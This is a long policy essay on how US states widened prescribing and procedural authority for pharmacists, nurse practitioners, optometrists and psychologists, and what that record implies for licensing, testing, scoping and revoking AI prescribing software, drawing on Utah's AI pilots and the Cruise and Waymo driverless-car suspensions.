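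Idaho no longer uses the four tests. Since 2024 pharmacists there have decided for themselves whether an act is legal. Under the Idaho Code, an act is legal if nothing expressly prohibits it, it is consistent with the pharmacist's "education, training, and experience", and a reasonable and prudent person with a similar background would consider it acceptable care. In 2025 the state also replaced fixed continuing education requirements with a duty to learn enough to remain competent, according to the Idaho Division of Occupational and Professional Licenses' *June 2025 Idaho State Newsletter* (2025).

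### What physicians feared

Physicians also predicted that care would become fragmented, because a patient's doctor might not know what the pharmacist had prescribed. They worried that pharmacists would sell patients unnecessary drugs. Doctors in Idaho have the same conflict of interest, since the state has more licensed outlets where physicians dispense drugs than it has retail pharmacies.

The most serious objection concerned missed diagnoses. One physician asked how a pharmacist would know "when a sore throat is a sore throat and when it's really cancer". A rule limiting pharmacists to minor conditions doesn't help here, because the pharmacist must determine whether the condition is minor before applying the rule.

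The dispute returned in 2024, when the Idaho Medical Association objected to a proposed rule that listed "diagnosing" among pharmacists' services. According to the Idaho Board of Pharmacy's *Minutes of 09/12/2024* (2024), the board replied that this changed nothing, because anyone who writes a valid prescription must first make a diagnosis. The board eventually removed the list of services from the rule, but a lawyer from the governor's office advised that pharmacists could still diagnose within their training. Idaho's experience is poor support for the idea that a narrow scope makes diagnosis unnecessary, since the state's own regulator believes pharmacists have to diagnose.

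The predicted harms don't seem to have appeared. Adams reported in 2020 that nobody had raised a patient safety concern with the board, and Broughel and colleagues found no obvious increase in risk. But Adams worked for the board that wrote the rules, and Broughel's group, at the free-market Mercatus Center, published only a year after the AMA's letter. Complaints could also miss some harms, because a man whose throat cancer was found eight months after a pharmacist gave him lozenges might not connect the two.

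Pharmacists also did not use all of their new authority. Broughel and colleagues explain that many were wary of prescribing because of liability and their employers' strict insurance policies, and that the chains that did offer prescribing offered it for only some of the permitted drugs. That caution probably protected patients. A software company whose business is prescribing has much less reason to hold back, so a state that copied Idaho's limits might not get the same restraint.

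### What the trials measured

In RxACTION, the best-known trial of pharmacist prescribing, Alberta pharmacists recruited 248 patients whose blood pressure was too high, and investigators randomly assigned each to a pharmacist who could prescribe or to usual care. After six months, systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) had fallen by 18.3 mmHg in the pharmacists' group and 11.8 mmHg in the usual-care group, according to *Coordinated Primary-Care Access in Rural and Suburban Alberta*. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the gap was 6.6 mmHg.

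The pharmacists' patients also had 2.32 times the odds of reaching their target. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Pharmacist prescribers improve blood pressure in hypertensive patients* describes them as twice as likely to reach it, which probably overstates the effect. For example, if 50% of the usual-care patients had reached the target, 2.32 times the odds would mean that 70% of the pharmacists' patients did, making them 1.4 times as likely to reach it.

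A larger Alberta trial, RxEACH, enrolled 723 people at high risk of heart disease. Pharmacists' care reduced their estimated risk by 21% compared with usual care, according to *The Effectiveness of Pharmacist Interventions on Cardiovascular Risk*.

These are good results, but the pharmacists followed up with their patients as well as prescribing. According to slides from VCU summarising 39 trials, pharmacists' care lowers blood pressure more when they see patients every month. Software that renewed the same tablets every 90 days wouldn't necessarily have any of this benefit. High blood pressure is also an unusually easy condition to manage by protocol, because a cheap device shows whether the treatment is working.

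In *Effectiveness and safety of pharmacist prescribing*, Teahan, Sharp and colleagues (2026) reviewed 39 studies with 153 outcomes. Pharmacists did significantly better on 46 outcomes and significantly worse on four, while 74 showed no significant difference. The other 29 lacked the statistics needed to judge significance. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence low or very low for every outcome, mostly because of possible bias. Only six of the 32 studies of effectiveness looked at independent prescribing. Eighteen involved agreements with a physician, so they give limited information about how pharmacists perform alone.

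Teahan and colleagues treat the lack of a significant difference as a sign of equivalent care, but small studies often miss real differences. If doctors harmed five of 50 patients and pharmacists harmed ten of 50, the difference wouldn't be statistically significant. The Cicero Institute goes further in *Toward Pharmacist Full Practice Authority* (2024), arguing that opponents will struggle to find studies in which pharmacists do worse. But such studies could be hard to find because nobody has run one large enough to detect a difference.

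There is less evidence on minor illnesses. In 2014–15, 35 English pharmacies offered a service for sore throats. The pharmacist scored the patient's symptoms on four criteria, did a strep test if the score warranted one, and offered antibiotics if the result was positive. Broughel and colleagues report that the evaluators concluded the service was feasible and could reduce unnecessary antibiotic use, which is weaker than showing that it did. A protocol like this is well suited to preventing needless prescriptions because a negative test gives the pharmacist a clear reason to refuse antibiotics, though it doesn't identify the cause of the sore throat.

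Future evaluations may also overlook missed diagnoses. *Identifying and measuring important outcomes for evaluating the impact of pharmacist prescribing* reports a vote by 30 experts, held before Ireland's planned expansion of pharmacists' prescribing, on which outcomes were critically important to measure. For common conditions, they agreed on seven, including access, cost, guideline concordance and whether patients had to consult someone else. The seven didn't include missed diagnoses or adverse events, though adverse events were on the list for other kinds of independent prescribing. Records of patients consulting someone else would reveal some missed diagnoses, but only if someone checked what the second clinician found.

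### The four tests applied to software

Suppose a state let software prescribe for any condition that met one of Idaho's former tests, and the state received applications for three products. One renews prescriptions for a statin (a drug that lowers cholesterol), one prescribes a first acne cream, and one adjusts the dose of a heart-failure drug.

| | Renewing a statin | Starting an acne cream | Adjusting a heart-failure drug |
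|---|---|---|---|
| No new diagnosis | Yes | No | Yes, on a literal reading |
| Minor and self-limiting | No | Yes, if the acne is mild | No |
| Waived test guides the decision | Possibly | No | Possibly |
| Emergency | No | No | Rarely |
| Result | Passes | Passes | Passes |

All three products pass the tests, although a mistake with the third could put a patient in hospital within days. The tests don't distinguish between the products because the first test depends on whether a doctor has already diagnosed the disease, which has little to do with how dangerous the next decision is.

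A narrow scope works best for renewing a statin. Most of the risks are well known and fit on a list: severe muscle pain, liver disease, pregnancy, or a new drug that interacts with the statin. The software can ask about every item every time, which a busy pharmacist may not do. It needs access to blood results where they matter, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy notes that liver tests are relevant to statins. Software should also follow Idaho's approach to oxygen readings and not make the decision if the protocol depends on a measurement it can't obtain.

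The acne cream is harder because the software has to make the diagnosis. After the 2018 session, Idaho's board added mild acne to the list of conditions for which pharmacists may prescribe. But a red, spotty face may be rosacea or a reaction to another drug, and acne with irregular periods can be a sign of a hormonal disorder. A pharmacist can look at the skin from several angles and ask about anything odd, whereas the software relies on whatever photographs the patient chose to send.

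A short trial may not include any of these unusual patients. If one applicant in 1,000 had a serious condition that looked like acne, there would be a 55% chance that none would be among the 600 patients whose cases doctors review in the first two stages of Nolla's pilot in Utah. Even if the software did well with ordinary acne, those reviews would then give the state no evidence of how it handles the exceptions.

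The heart-failure product passes only if "new diagnosis" means a new disease. A patient who has become more breathless may have retained fluid because his heart is weaker, he stopped taking his tablets, or he started taking a common painkiller. Or he may have pneumonia. A program that raises his diuretic dose has in effect decided among these explanations, even though his records have listed heart failure for years.

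Some dose changes don't require that kind of decision. Doctors usually start certain heart-failure drugs at a low dose and raise it in planned steps while the patient is stable. In one study in Teahan and colleagues' review, pharmacists' patients reached the target dose of one such drug significantly more often than doctors' patients, with fewer clinic visits. Software might handle these increases well if it had recent blood pressure, potassium and kidney results. A statute could therefore allow planned increases in stable patients and require a clinician to respond to new symptoms. The limit would then depend on the patient's condition that day as well as the disease and the drug.

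### What a pharmacist brings to a narrow task

Idaho could use loose tests because it applied them to people who had pharmacy degrees and could lose their licences. Jennifer Adams, an associate dean at Idaho State University, told the Idaho Board of Pharmacy that pharmacy students learn to assess patients, interpret medical tests and refer people to other professionals. A pharmacist who sells a man travel-sickness tablets can notice that one side of his face is drooping, though no protocol for travel sickness mentions it.

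Software that works through a fixed questionnaire would miss the drooping face, but a modern general-purpose model has learned the signs of a stroke and of thousands of rare diseases that a pharmacist may never have heard of. If the patient describes his symptoms or sends a video, the model may detect the problem sooner than the pharmacist would. A state should therefore limit what the software may prescribe, but not which problems it may detect and escalate. Restricting the model to 12 approved questions would make it easier to test but also remove one of its best safety features.

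That breadth is useful only if the model applies it reliably, so the regulator should test it with invented patients whose real problem is unrelated to their request. For instance, a woman renewing a statin might mention in passing that her chest feels tight when she climbs the stairs. Renewing the drug may be correct, but the software would fail the test if it did nothing else.

Idaho's current law would be a poor model for software, because it relies on each pharmacist to know the limits of her own "education, training, and experience". A program has no comparable education, and its developer would decide what it was competent to do. The four tests are easier to apply to software, because someone other than the developer can check most of them.

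### Widening the scope one step at a time

Adams attributes Idaho's expansion to a "successful track record" at each stage, but the legislature never specified what would count as success. The early bills addressed problems such as low vaccination rates and opioid overdoses, and the board later chose drugs that pharmacists had prescribed safely elsewhere. Some limits also disappeared. The Idaho Code (2019) still required pharmacists to follow a drug's FDA-approved labelling, but the 2021 text of the four tests doesn't include this requirement.

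The power to decide which drugs a pharmacist may prescribe also moved, from legislators to the board and then to the individual pharmacist. This may be reasonable for a professional who treats one patient at a time and often has other ways to earn a living. If the power moved the same way for software, the company that profits from a wider scope would end up setting that scope.

Small steps can also add up to a large change that nobody has tested as a whole. Utah's pharmacists went from three-day emergency supplies to 30-day ones, and the state's AI office then cited the 30-day rule to support software that can renew drugs for 90 days. A 90-day renewal is 30 times as long as the original three-day supply, which gives side effects much more time to develop.

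A legislature could avoid this by writing the steps into the statute in advance, with the evidence needed for each. For statins, the software might begin by renewing prescriptions at an unchanged dose, then raise doses according to a plan, and finally start the drug in new patients. The statute should keep the software at its current step until the company provides the evidence required for the next one, even if no regulator objects to the move.

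The evidence should come from the new task, because success at renewing statins doesn't show that software can decide who needs them. Pharmacists can't easily provide such evidence before they have the authority to do the task, but software can through silent deployment, in which its decisions are recorded but not acted on. By the time the company applied to start new patients on statins, it could have thousands of these decisions to compare with doctors' own.

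The statute should also require follow-up, because the regulator can't learn from silent decisions what happens to patients afterwards. The regulator could check a random sample of patients' records six months later for hospital admissions and for new diagnoses that might explain the original symptoms. The sample should include people the software turned away, since an unnecessary refusal can also do harm. Waiting six months between steps would slow a company down, but with a shorter wait the regulator would miss many of the slow-growing diseases that worried Idaho's physicians.

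## What happened when other professions lost their supervisors

Idaho's pharmacists gained their authority one type of drug at a time. Nurse practitioners, who are nurses with graduate training, already diagnosed patients and prescribed drugs, but they usually had to work under a doctor's supervision. By 2021 about half the states had dropped that requirement, some only for nurses who had completed a set period of practice. A few states let optometrists operate with lasers, and in the 1990s the US military taught psychologists to prescribe. Doctors' organisations fought most of these changes and predicted that patients would suffer.

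### Two studies of nurse practitioners

In the best-known trial, published in JAMA in 2000, Mary Mundinger and colleagues at Columbia University randomly assigned 1,316 patients to a primary care doctor or to a nurse practitioner with the same authority. Random assignment matters because sicker patients otherwise tend to see doctors. After six months the two groups were about equally healthy and had used similar amounts of care, according to FPM's *Monitor* (2000). Among patients with high blood pressure, those assigned to nurse practitioners had slightly lower diastolic pressure (the lower number in a reading), according to *A Citation Analysis of the Top 50 Most Cited Nurse Practitioner Publications*. Lenz, Mundinger and colleagues followed 406 of the adults for two years and found no differences in health between the groups (*Primary care outcomes in patients treated by nurse practitioners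 or physicians*, 2004).

The internist Harold Sox argued in an accompanying editorial that six months was too short and that the patients, mostly Hispanic women in their 40s, were atypical. He also wanted to know how well the nurses made diagnoses and handled patients with several complex problems. The AMA complained of a "narrow population", according to California Healthline. These objections were reasonable, because a fairly healthy woman of 45 is unlikely to come to much harm in six months, whoever treats her.

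Chan and Chen (2022), in *The Productivity of Professions*, reached a less favourable result in a harder setting. They studied 1.1 million visits to 44 emergency departments run by the Veterans Health Administration, which has let nurse practitioners work without supervision since December 2016. The nurses saw younger and healthier patients than the doctors did, so the raw rates of preventable hospitalisation within 30 days, 0.8% for the nurses' patients and 1.4% for the doctors', are not a fair comparison.

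Chan and Chen avoided this problem by using the staff rota. The number of nurse practitioners on duty varies from day to day, but departments set their schedules months in advance and patients don't know who is working when they arrive. Patients who come on a day with two nurse practitioners are therefore about as ill as those who come on a day with one, but more of them see a nurse practitioner.

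Suppose that with an extra nurse practitioner, 20 more patients in every 100 see a nurse instead of a doctor, and the department's rate of preventable hospitalisations rises from 1.25% to 1.30%. If the nurse affects only the patients she treats, those 20 patients account for the whole increase of 0.05 percentage points. Their own risk therefore rose by 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or 0.25 percentage points, on average.

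Chan and Chen found two or three more preventable hospitalisations per 1,000 patients, a 20% increase. Visits were also 11% longer and cost 7% more. The study found no significant effect on deaths, but its confidence interval runs from about three fewer deaths per 1,000 patients to one more.

Both studies can be right. Emergency patients are sicker than most people in primary care, and a primary care patient whose nurse misses something can come back next week. The Columbia trial was also too small to detect an effect like Chan and Chen's. If its patients had faced the same risks as theirs and been split evenly between the two groups, about eight in the doctors' group and ten in the nurses' group would have had a preventable hospitalisation within a month. A trial would need about 34,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

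Later research on primary care is mostly reassuring but provides less evidence about nurses working alone. *The impact of physician–nurse task shifting in primary care* (Martínez-González, Tandjung and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 12 randomised trials with 22,617 patients and found that most of the nurses followed structured protocols. *Doing More with Less* (Currie and Zhang, 2025) used the near-random assignment of veterans to primary care providers and, according to Chan and Chen's summary, found that nurse practitioners and physician assistants may do no worse than doctors. But nearly all of its data come from before the veterans' system removed supervision.

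### Which patients did worse

Legislators tend to assume that a less trained provider will do the most harm in complex cases, so they limit the provider to simple ones. An average error rate can hide such harm. Suppose software treats 10,000 patients, 500 of whom have complex problems. It makes mistakes with 1% of the ordinary patients and 16% of the complex ones, while doctors treating the same patients would make mistakes with 2% and 8%. The software makes 175 mistakes in total and the doctors 230, so the software looks safer even though it makes mistakes with twice as many of the complex patients.

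Chan and Chen found that nurse practitioners' extra costs rose with the severity of the case, reaching 25% for the most severe 5% of patients. But preventable hospitalisations rose among the less complex patients, didn't rise significantly in the most complex quarter, and fell by three percentage points among the most severe 5%.

The likely reason is that the nurses were more cautious with people who were obviously ill and sent home those who seemed to have minor problems. They raised the share of the most severe patients admitted to hospital by 26 percentage points, and a patient already in hospital is less likely to need a preventable admission later.

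Prescription software could easily behave in the same way. A program that escalates every alarming case would do well on a test made up of such cases but miss the patient whose kidney disease has so far caused only tiredness. A rule limiting the software to simple cases would not exclude this patient, just as Idaho's rule on minor conditions might not exclude a patient with throat cancer. A statute that requires separate results for different groups should include simple and complex cases among those groups.

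The study also found large differences within each profession. A randomly chosen nurse practitioner outperformed a randomly chosen doctor 38% of the time, despite having about half as many years of training. A licence based on profession is therefore a crude guide to how well someone practises. States can test each AI product separately, so they don't need to approve or reject AI systems as a group.

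### What the supervisor added

All the nurse practitioners in both studies had authority to work alone. The studies compared them with doctors rather than with supervised nurses, so the results show little about the effect of supervision.

Comparisons between states offer more direct evidence. California Health Care Foundation's *Transition to Practice for California's Nurse Practitioners* (2021) cites studies in which states that let nurse practitioners work independently had fewer hospital readmissions and less emergency department use. But these states may differ in other ways, such as their residents' health. Chan and Chen call the findings on laws allowing independent practice "varied and somewhat mixed". One study found little effect on access or prices, while another found better access and outcomes in mental health.

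A trial that compared prescribing software with doctors would leave the same question open. If the software did slightly worse, a legislature still wouldn't know whether a doctor's approval would have prevented the extra mistakes. For low-risk drugs, a state could find out by randomly choosing which of the software's renewals a doctor must approve first, then comparing how the two groups of patients fare.

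### Independence after a number of hours

Many legislatures compromised by requiring a period of supervised practice before independence. California's AB 890, signed in 2020, lets a nurse practitioner work without a doctor's supervision in certain settings after at least three full-time years or 4,600 hours, and in any setting after three more years.

The required period varies widely between states. In 2021 Colorado required 750 hours, less than five months of full-time work, while Arkansas required 6,240, or three years, and even then didn't grant full independence. Fifteen states had no such period, including Delaware, which had just abolished its 4,000-hour requirement. Differences in how fast nurses learn surely don't explain an eightfold gap between Colorado and Arkansas, so the numbers probably reflect what each legislature could agree on.

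Susanne Phillips, the nurse practitioner who wrote the California Health Care Foundation's report, concludes that the evidence so far doesn't show that these periods improved care. The evidence doesn't show that they were useless either, and she asks for more research. Chan and Chen's results suggest that experience helps with some things. The gap between nurses and doctors in length of stay was about half as large for visits to providers who had seen more patients with the same diagnosis, but the gap in preventable hospitalisations was no smaller.

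California's law has also had less effect than either side expected. By February 2026, only about 2,700 of the state's 45,540 licensed nurse practitioners had completed the first step, according to the California Board of Registered Nursing (2026). Some employers don't let even those nurses use their new authority. Hooper Lundy's *California Releases “104 NP” Application* explains that the state has since opened applications for the second step. Hospitals could be just as slow to let software act alone after a statute allowed it, particularly if they expected to pay for its mistakes.

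Requiring a set number of hours makes some sense for a person, because in 4,600 hours a nurse will misjudge some patients, find out about some of those mistakes, and remember them. A program learns nothing from a shift unless its developer uses the results to change it, and after the change, the earlier hours were worked by a different program. Two hundred copies running at once could also complete the 4,600 hours in 23.

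For software, a statute should require a number of cases in which someone has checked what happened to the patient, rather than a number of hours. It should set separate numbers for simple and complex cases, and restart the count for any kind of case that an update is likely to affect. Because some harms take months to appear, a company couldn't meet this requirement in a few days.

### Laser surgery in Oklahoma

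Since 1998 Oklahoma has let optometrists perform laser trabeculoplasty, which treats the eye's drainage tissue to lower the pressure that causes damage in glaucoma. Optometrists test eyes and treat some eye diseases but haven't been to medical school. In 2016 Joshua Stein and colleagues published the first comparison of optometrists' results with those of ophthalmologists, who are doctors. Szmyd, a doctor opposing a similar bill in New Hampshire, attached the whole paper to his testimony, *House Bill 349 Will Allow Optometrists to Perform Laser Eye Surgery*.

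Stein and colleagues used payment claims from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, for 1,384 eyes. Patients had the laser treatment repeated in 35.9% of the eyes first treated by optometrists and 15.1% of those first treated by ophthalmologists. After adjustment for age, race, place of residence and other factors, the optometrists' patients were almost three times as likely to have a repeat treatment at any given time.

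An Oklahoma course for optometrists lasted two days, with nine hours of lectures and four hours in a laboratory. By contrast, the average ophthalmologist performs 14 of these procedures and 83 other laser procedures as a trainee.

But a second treatment doesn't necessarily mean the first went wrong. Nearly all of the difference arose within six months, by which time 24.9% of the eyes treated by optometrists and 3.9% of those treated by ophthalmologists had been treated again. Over the next two and a half years, the ophthalmologists' patients had more repeat treatments than the optometrists' patients. Some optometrists may have deliberately split the treatment into two sessions to avoid inflammation, which would be harmless or even careful. Others may have treated the eye again before the first session had time to work.

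Money could also explain some of it. Medicare's fee for the procedure includes any normal follow-up in the first ten days. Between the 11th day and the 30th, optometrists' patients had a 10.3% chance of another treatment, against 1.1% for ophthalmologists' patients. Stein and colleagues mention this possibility but know of no reports that optometrists systematically do it. Their data contain no measurements of eye pressure, so they couldn't tell which explanation was right or whether anyone's sight suffered. They advised legislatures to be cautious until those questions were answered.

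The American Academy of Ophthalmology helped pay for the study, as Schuman, Cantor and Heuer acknowledge in an article for the academy. British researchers later found that optometrists and ophthalmologists got similar results from a common form of the treatment for up to 24 months, according to Review Education Group's *In UK, SLTs by optometry as safe and effective*. This is good evidence that optometrists can learn the procedure, but weaker evidence for Oklahoma's law, because the British researchers recommend that optometrists perform it with "appropriate training and oversight".

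Records that are easy to collect could pose the same difficulty for statutes on AI. If patients of a prescribing service often returned for a different drug, the service might be either choosing badly or starting cautiously and adjusting. To find out which, a state should require the company to record blood pressure, test results or whatever else the drug is supposed to improve.

### Ten military psychologists

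The US military was more cautious with psychologists, who treat mental illness but normally can't prescribe drugs. In 1991, at Congress's direction, it began training a few of them to prescribe psychiatric drugs. The first class spent two years in the classroom and one treating patients under supervision, and later classes spent a year on each. Ten had graduated by 1997.

The psychologists' authority had limits similar to those in Utah's pilots. Guidelines suggested a formulary, restricted them to patients aged 18 to 65, and required a year of supervision after graduation. According to *Prescribing Psychologists* (1999), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, psychiatrists reviewed the chart of every patient who received medication. Some also sat in on appointments or required written approval before a psychologist started, stopped or changed a drug. Hospitals eventually gave seven of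 the ten psychologists full independence and let an eighth practise independently with outpatients.

The supervisors all rated the care as good and knew of no patient it had harmed. Some had been sceptical at first, and one psychiatrist had asked the AMA whether supervising a prescribing psychologist was ethical. The American College of Neuropsychopharmacology's *DoD Prescribing Psychologists* (1998) also concluded that the graduates had prescribed safely, after an outside panel of psychiatrists and psychologists interviewed them and read some of their charts.

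Still, the trial had no control group, and the supervisors knew whose work they were judging. It also can't show how thousands of ordinary psychologists would do, because it included only ten selected volunteers, who had at least two years of training and a psychiatrist checking their charts.

Congress ended the programme in June 1997, although there was no sign that it had hurt anyone. GAO's *Defense Health Care* (1997) had found that the military already had more psychiatrists than it needed. The American Psychiatric Association called the programme "a major boondoggle" and pointed out that it had cost about $610,000 per graduate. Two years later GAO estimated that the graduates would cost about 7% more over their careers than the psychiatrists and psychologists who would otherwise have treated their patients.

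States that later allowed psychologists to prescribe kept much of the military's sequence. New Mexico's 2002 law required extra training, a national examination and a period under a doctor's supervision before a psychologist could prescribe independently. Even then, the psychologist had to stay in contact with the patient's doctor.

### What persuaded legislatures

Outcome data seldom came before the rules changed. Oklahoma's optometrists had been using lasers for 18 years when Stein and colleagues published their comparison, and Kentucky and Louisiana had already followed Oklahoma's example. The veterans' system freed its nurse practitioners from supervision almost six years before Chan and Chen's paper appeared. The military did run its trial before any of the state laws, but the programme ended despite good results after Congress's auditors decided that nobody needed it.

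Shortages carried more weight. AB 890's supporters wanted to improve care in parts of California with too few doctors, and optometrists have told legislators that there aren't enough ophthalmologists. A shortage is a good reason to accept some risk if the new providers reach the patients who lack care. They may not have done so in Oklahoma, Kentucky and Louisiana. A study of Medicare claims from 2016 to 2020, also led by an ophthalmologist, found that letting optometrists perform laser procedures there hadn't shortened patients' journeys, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Expanding optometrist scope of practice did not reduce travel times*.

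Software is more likely than optometrists were to improve rural access, because it doesn't need to move to a small town. But patients still need an internet connection, a pharmacy and sometimes a blood test. A statute justified by improved access should require companies to report where their patients live and whether those patients had another source of care.

Doctors' and nurses' groups have both used the research selectively. The AMA, which campaigns against wider authority for nurses, publicised Chan and Chen's findings in *Nurse practitioners’ care linked to 11% longer stays in the ED*. The headline is accurate, but it omits that the nurse outperformed the doctor in 38% of comparisons.

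### When a board regulates its competitors

Dentists in North Carolina complained to the state's dental board that non-dentists were whitening teeth for less money. Six of the board's eight members had to be practising dentists. The state's dental law didn't mention whitening, but the board sent at least 47 official letters telling providers and manufacturers to stop. Many of the letters warned that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime, and the non-dentists stopped offering whitening.

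The Federal Trade Commission brought an antitrust case against the board. The board argued that federal antitrust law didn't apply to it because it was a state agency. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to three in *North Carolina Bd. of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). The Court held that if people who compete in a market control the board that regulates it, the board is immune only when it carries out a clear state policy and the state actively supervises it.

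For supervision to count as active, the supervisor must examine the substance of the board's decision, have the power to veto or change it, and not compete in the market. The "mere potential" for supervision isn't enough.

A medical board made up mainly of practising doctors would face much the same risk if it ordered a company to stop renewing prescriptions for $4. Utah's board avoided most of this risk because it only asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot, and state officials made the decision. If a legislature gave such a board the power to refuse licences to software, it should also name an official who isn't a practising doctor to review each refusal.

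After the ruling, a board of doctors without immunity can still win by showing that its refusal didn't unreasonably restrain competition. A refusal would be much easier to defend if the software had missed 15% of unsafe renewals in a published test than if the board had merely said that medicine requires a human.

A legislature has more freedom than a board, because antitrust law doesn't restrict a state acting as a sovereign. If it wants a doctor to approve every prescription, it can say so in the statute. Leaving the statute vague would be risky if the legislature expects a board of doctors to add that rule later, as North Carolina's board of dentists did with teeth whitening.

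The Court's reasoning extends beyond doctors. If AI companies' employees or investors controlled a licensing board, they would also be regulating their own market, and might approve their own products and block a rival's. The Cicero Institute's proposed board would carry a similar risk if its four technical experts had ties to the companies.

Doctors should have some part in evaluating the software, since they are the most likely to recognise a dangerous prescription. In the military's evaluation, psychiatrists and psychologists read the charts together, but neither profession decided whether the programme would continue. Doctors and pharmacists could similarly grade the software's decisions, while an official who competes with neither the doctors nor the company decides on the licence.

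## What should suspend or end the authority

Even a careful official will sometimes license software that turns out to be dangerous, or that becomes dangerous after an update. A statute therefore needs revocation triggers. The main candidates differ in how much evidence they need:

- A single severe event, such as a death, is hard to ignore, but it may have nothing to do with the software.
- A measured error rate is fairer, but reviewers need time to measure it.
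- A change of model can prompt a retest before anyone comes to harm, though most updates are harmless.
- A failure to report an incident suggests that the regulator can't trust the company's other figures either.
- A fixed expiry date requires no evidence, because the authority ends unless someone decides to renew it.

A severe event should lead to a pause and an investigation, but it shouldn't automatically end the authority. Suppose doctors caused one severe injury in every 10,000 renewals and software caused one in every 20,000. A software service that issued 3,000 renewals a month would still severely injure someone about every seven months. A law that banned the software after the first injury would send its patients back to doctors, who cause such injuries twice as often in this example.

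### How fast regulators can act

A medical board that wants to take away a doctor's licence usually has to investigate, bring charges, hold a hearing and prove its case. In California it needs clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil lawsuits require. The process can take years, and the doctor can usually keep practising in the meantime. If patients are in immediate danger, for instance because a surgeon operates drunk, the board can suspend the doctor before holding a hearing.

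The FDA relies heavily on manufacturers to report problems and recall devices. A company has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to, and five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Most recalls are voluntary, and a software recall often means an update, so the device stays in use. The agency can also order a company to stop distributing a device.

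Either Utah or Doctronic may end their agreement "at any time, and for any reason", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic loses its protection as soon as it receives notice, which can be sent by email.

| | What the regulator must show | How soon the authority can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary board discipline | A violation, proved at a hearing | Months or years |
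| Emergency board suspension | Immediate danger to the public | At once, with a hearing afterwards |
| FDA order to stop distribution | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death | At once, with a hearing afterwards |
| Utah's AI pilots | Nothing | When the company receives notice |

Utah can move this quickly because a company has no property right in its place in a pilot. A permanent licence would probably give the company a right to a hearing, as a doctor has. A legislature that wants permanent licences should therefore provide in the statute for immediate suspension followed by a prompt hearing. The statute should also require the company, once the regulator has credible evidence of danger, to show that its software is safe before it acts alone again. That requirement would be harsh on a doctor, who might lose her livelihood over a false complaint, but a company can keep serving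 patients in the meantime if doctors approve its software's decisions.

### Stop rules in Utah's pilots

When the Utah Department of Commerce refused to suspend Doctronic in April, it wrote that the AI office had "absolute authority to modify or cancel the pilot" if the software missed its safety benchmarks. But the benchmarks have no numbers, so the software can't clearly miss one. If the company breaks another obligation, the office may ask for a plan to fix the problem and nullify the agreement if the plan is inadequate. That process is sensible for a late report but would be too slow if the software were failing to detect pregnancies, and the office would then have to use its general power to end the agreement.

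Legion's agreement sets numbers that its software must meet to advance to a later stage, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gives no agreement rate at which the software would have to move back to an earlier one. The software could qualify at 99.2% and later fall to 96% without crossing any published limit.

The state has a firmer rule for Nolla and Expect Fitness, whose software can start a treatment. Each company must report a severe adverse event, critical system failure or data breach within 24 hours. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, this triggers an immediate pause, and doctors go back to reviewing every case. This is the best stop rule in any of the pilots, because it doesn't depend on an official being willing to use it and patients can still get treatment. It still sets no numerical limit on the error rate.

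The rule also works only if the company finds out about the event. A patient with a bleeding stomach goes to an emergency department, where the staff might not ask which website renewed her prescription. Doctronic has to report only the harm "of which Participant becomes aware". The state could look for harm the company misses by comparing the company's patient list with hospital records every month.

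In one respect, Nolla's contract gives the state less control than Doctronic's does. Doctronic must follow any further safeguards that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy prescribes. Nolla must follow those already in its agreement, and changes to its plan need every party's signature, according to the office. To add a safeguard that Nolla opposed, the office might have to threaten to end the pilot.

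Expiry dates have had little visible effect so far. On 4 November, 11 days after Doctronic's term was due to end, *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) described the pilot as still in its first phase.

Expiry could soon matter much more in Utah. On 24 November the state's AI office posted a draft bill for the 2027 session that would let software act before a clinician's review only under a temporary agreement, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). Even with every extension the office can grant, these agreements end after three years and the ordinary rules then apply in full, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*. Unless the legislature changes that limit, even software with an excellent record would then have to stop acting alone. An expiry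 date usefully forces someone to look at the evidence, but the law should let the regulator renew the authority if the evidence is good.

### Cruise and Waymo

Driverless cars are the longest-running case of machine authority that a state can take away. On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

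On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver, with immediate effect. It considered the cars unsafe for the public and found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise at first showed officials a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this, but later admitted giving federal investigators a false report that omitted the dragging.

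The suspension was legally temporary, and Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. But Cruise never resumed its driverless passenger service, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. A regulator that knows a suspension may put a company out of business could hesitate to impose one, which is another reason to have milder options.

Cruise's case also suggests a problem with Utah's automatic pause. If reporting an injury stops the software at once, a company has a reason to decide that a doubtful case doesn't need to be reported. The state can weaken that incentive by lifting the pause quickly when the software wasn't at fault, and by making the penalty for concealment much worse for the company than the pause.

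In November 2026 the DMV took a narrower measure against Waymo. It barred the company's driverless cars from all California freeways from 11 November but still allowed them on surface streets (Inquisitr, *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets*, 2026). Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Highway 280 (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). After the ban, Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets.

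Waymo had a very good average safety record. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which Fortune reported in November 2026, Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

That average is weak evidence about freeways. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that Waymo offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas. The cars therefore probably drove most of those miles on city streets. The DMV also acted only after corrective measures had failed to keep the cars out of construction zones. Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second time in 2026 that Waymo had halted freeway rides in the state over safety. Road workers stand a few feet from fast traffic, so a regulator should not wait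 for a car to kill one before it acts.

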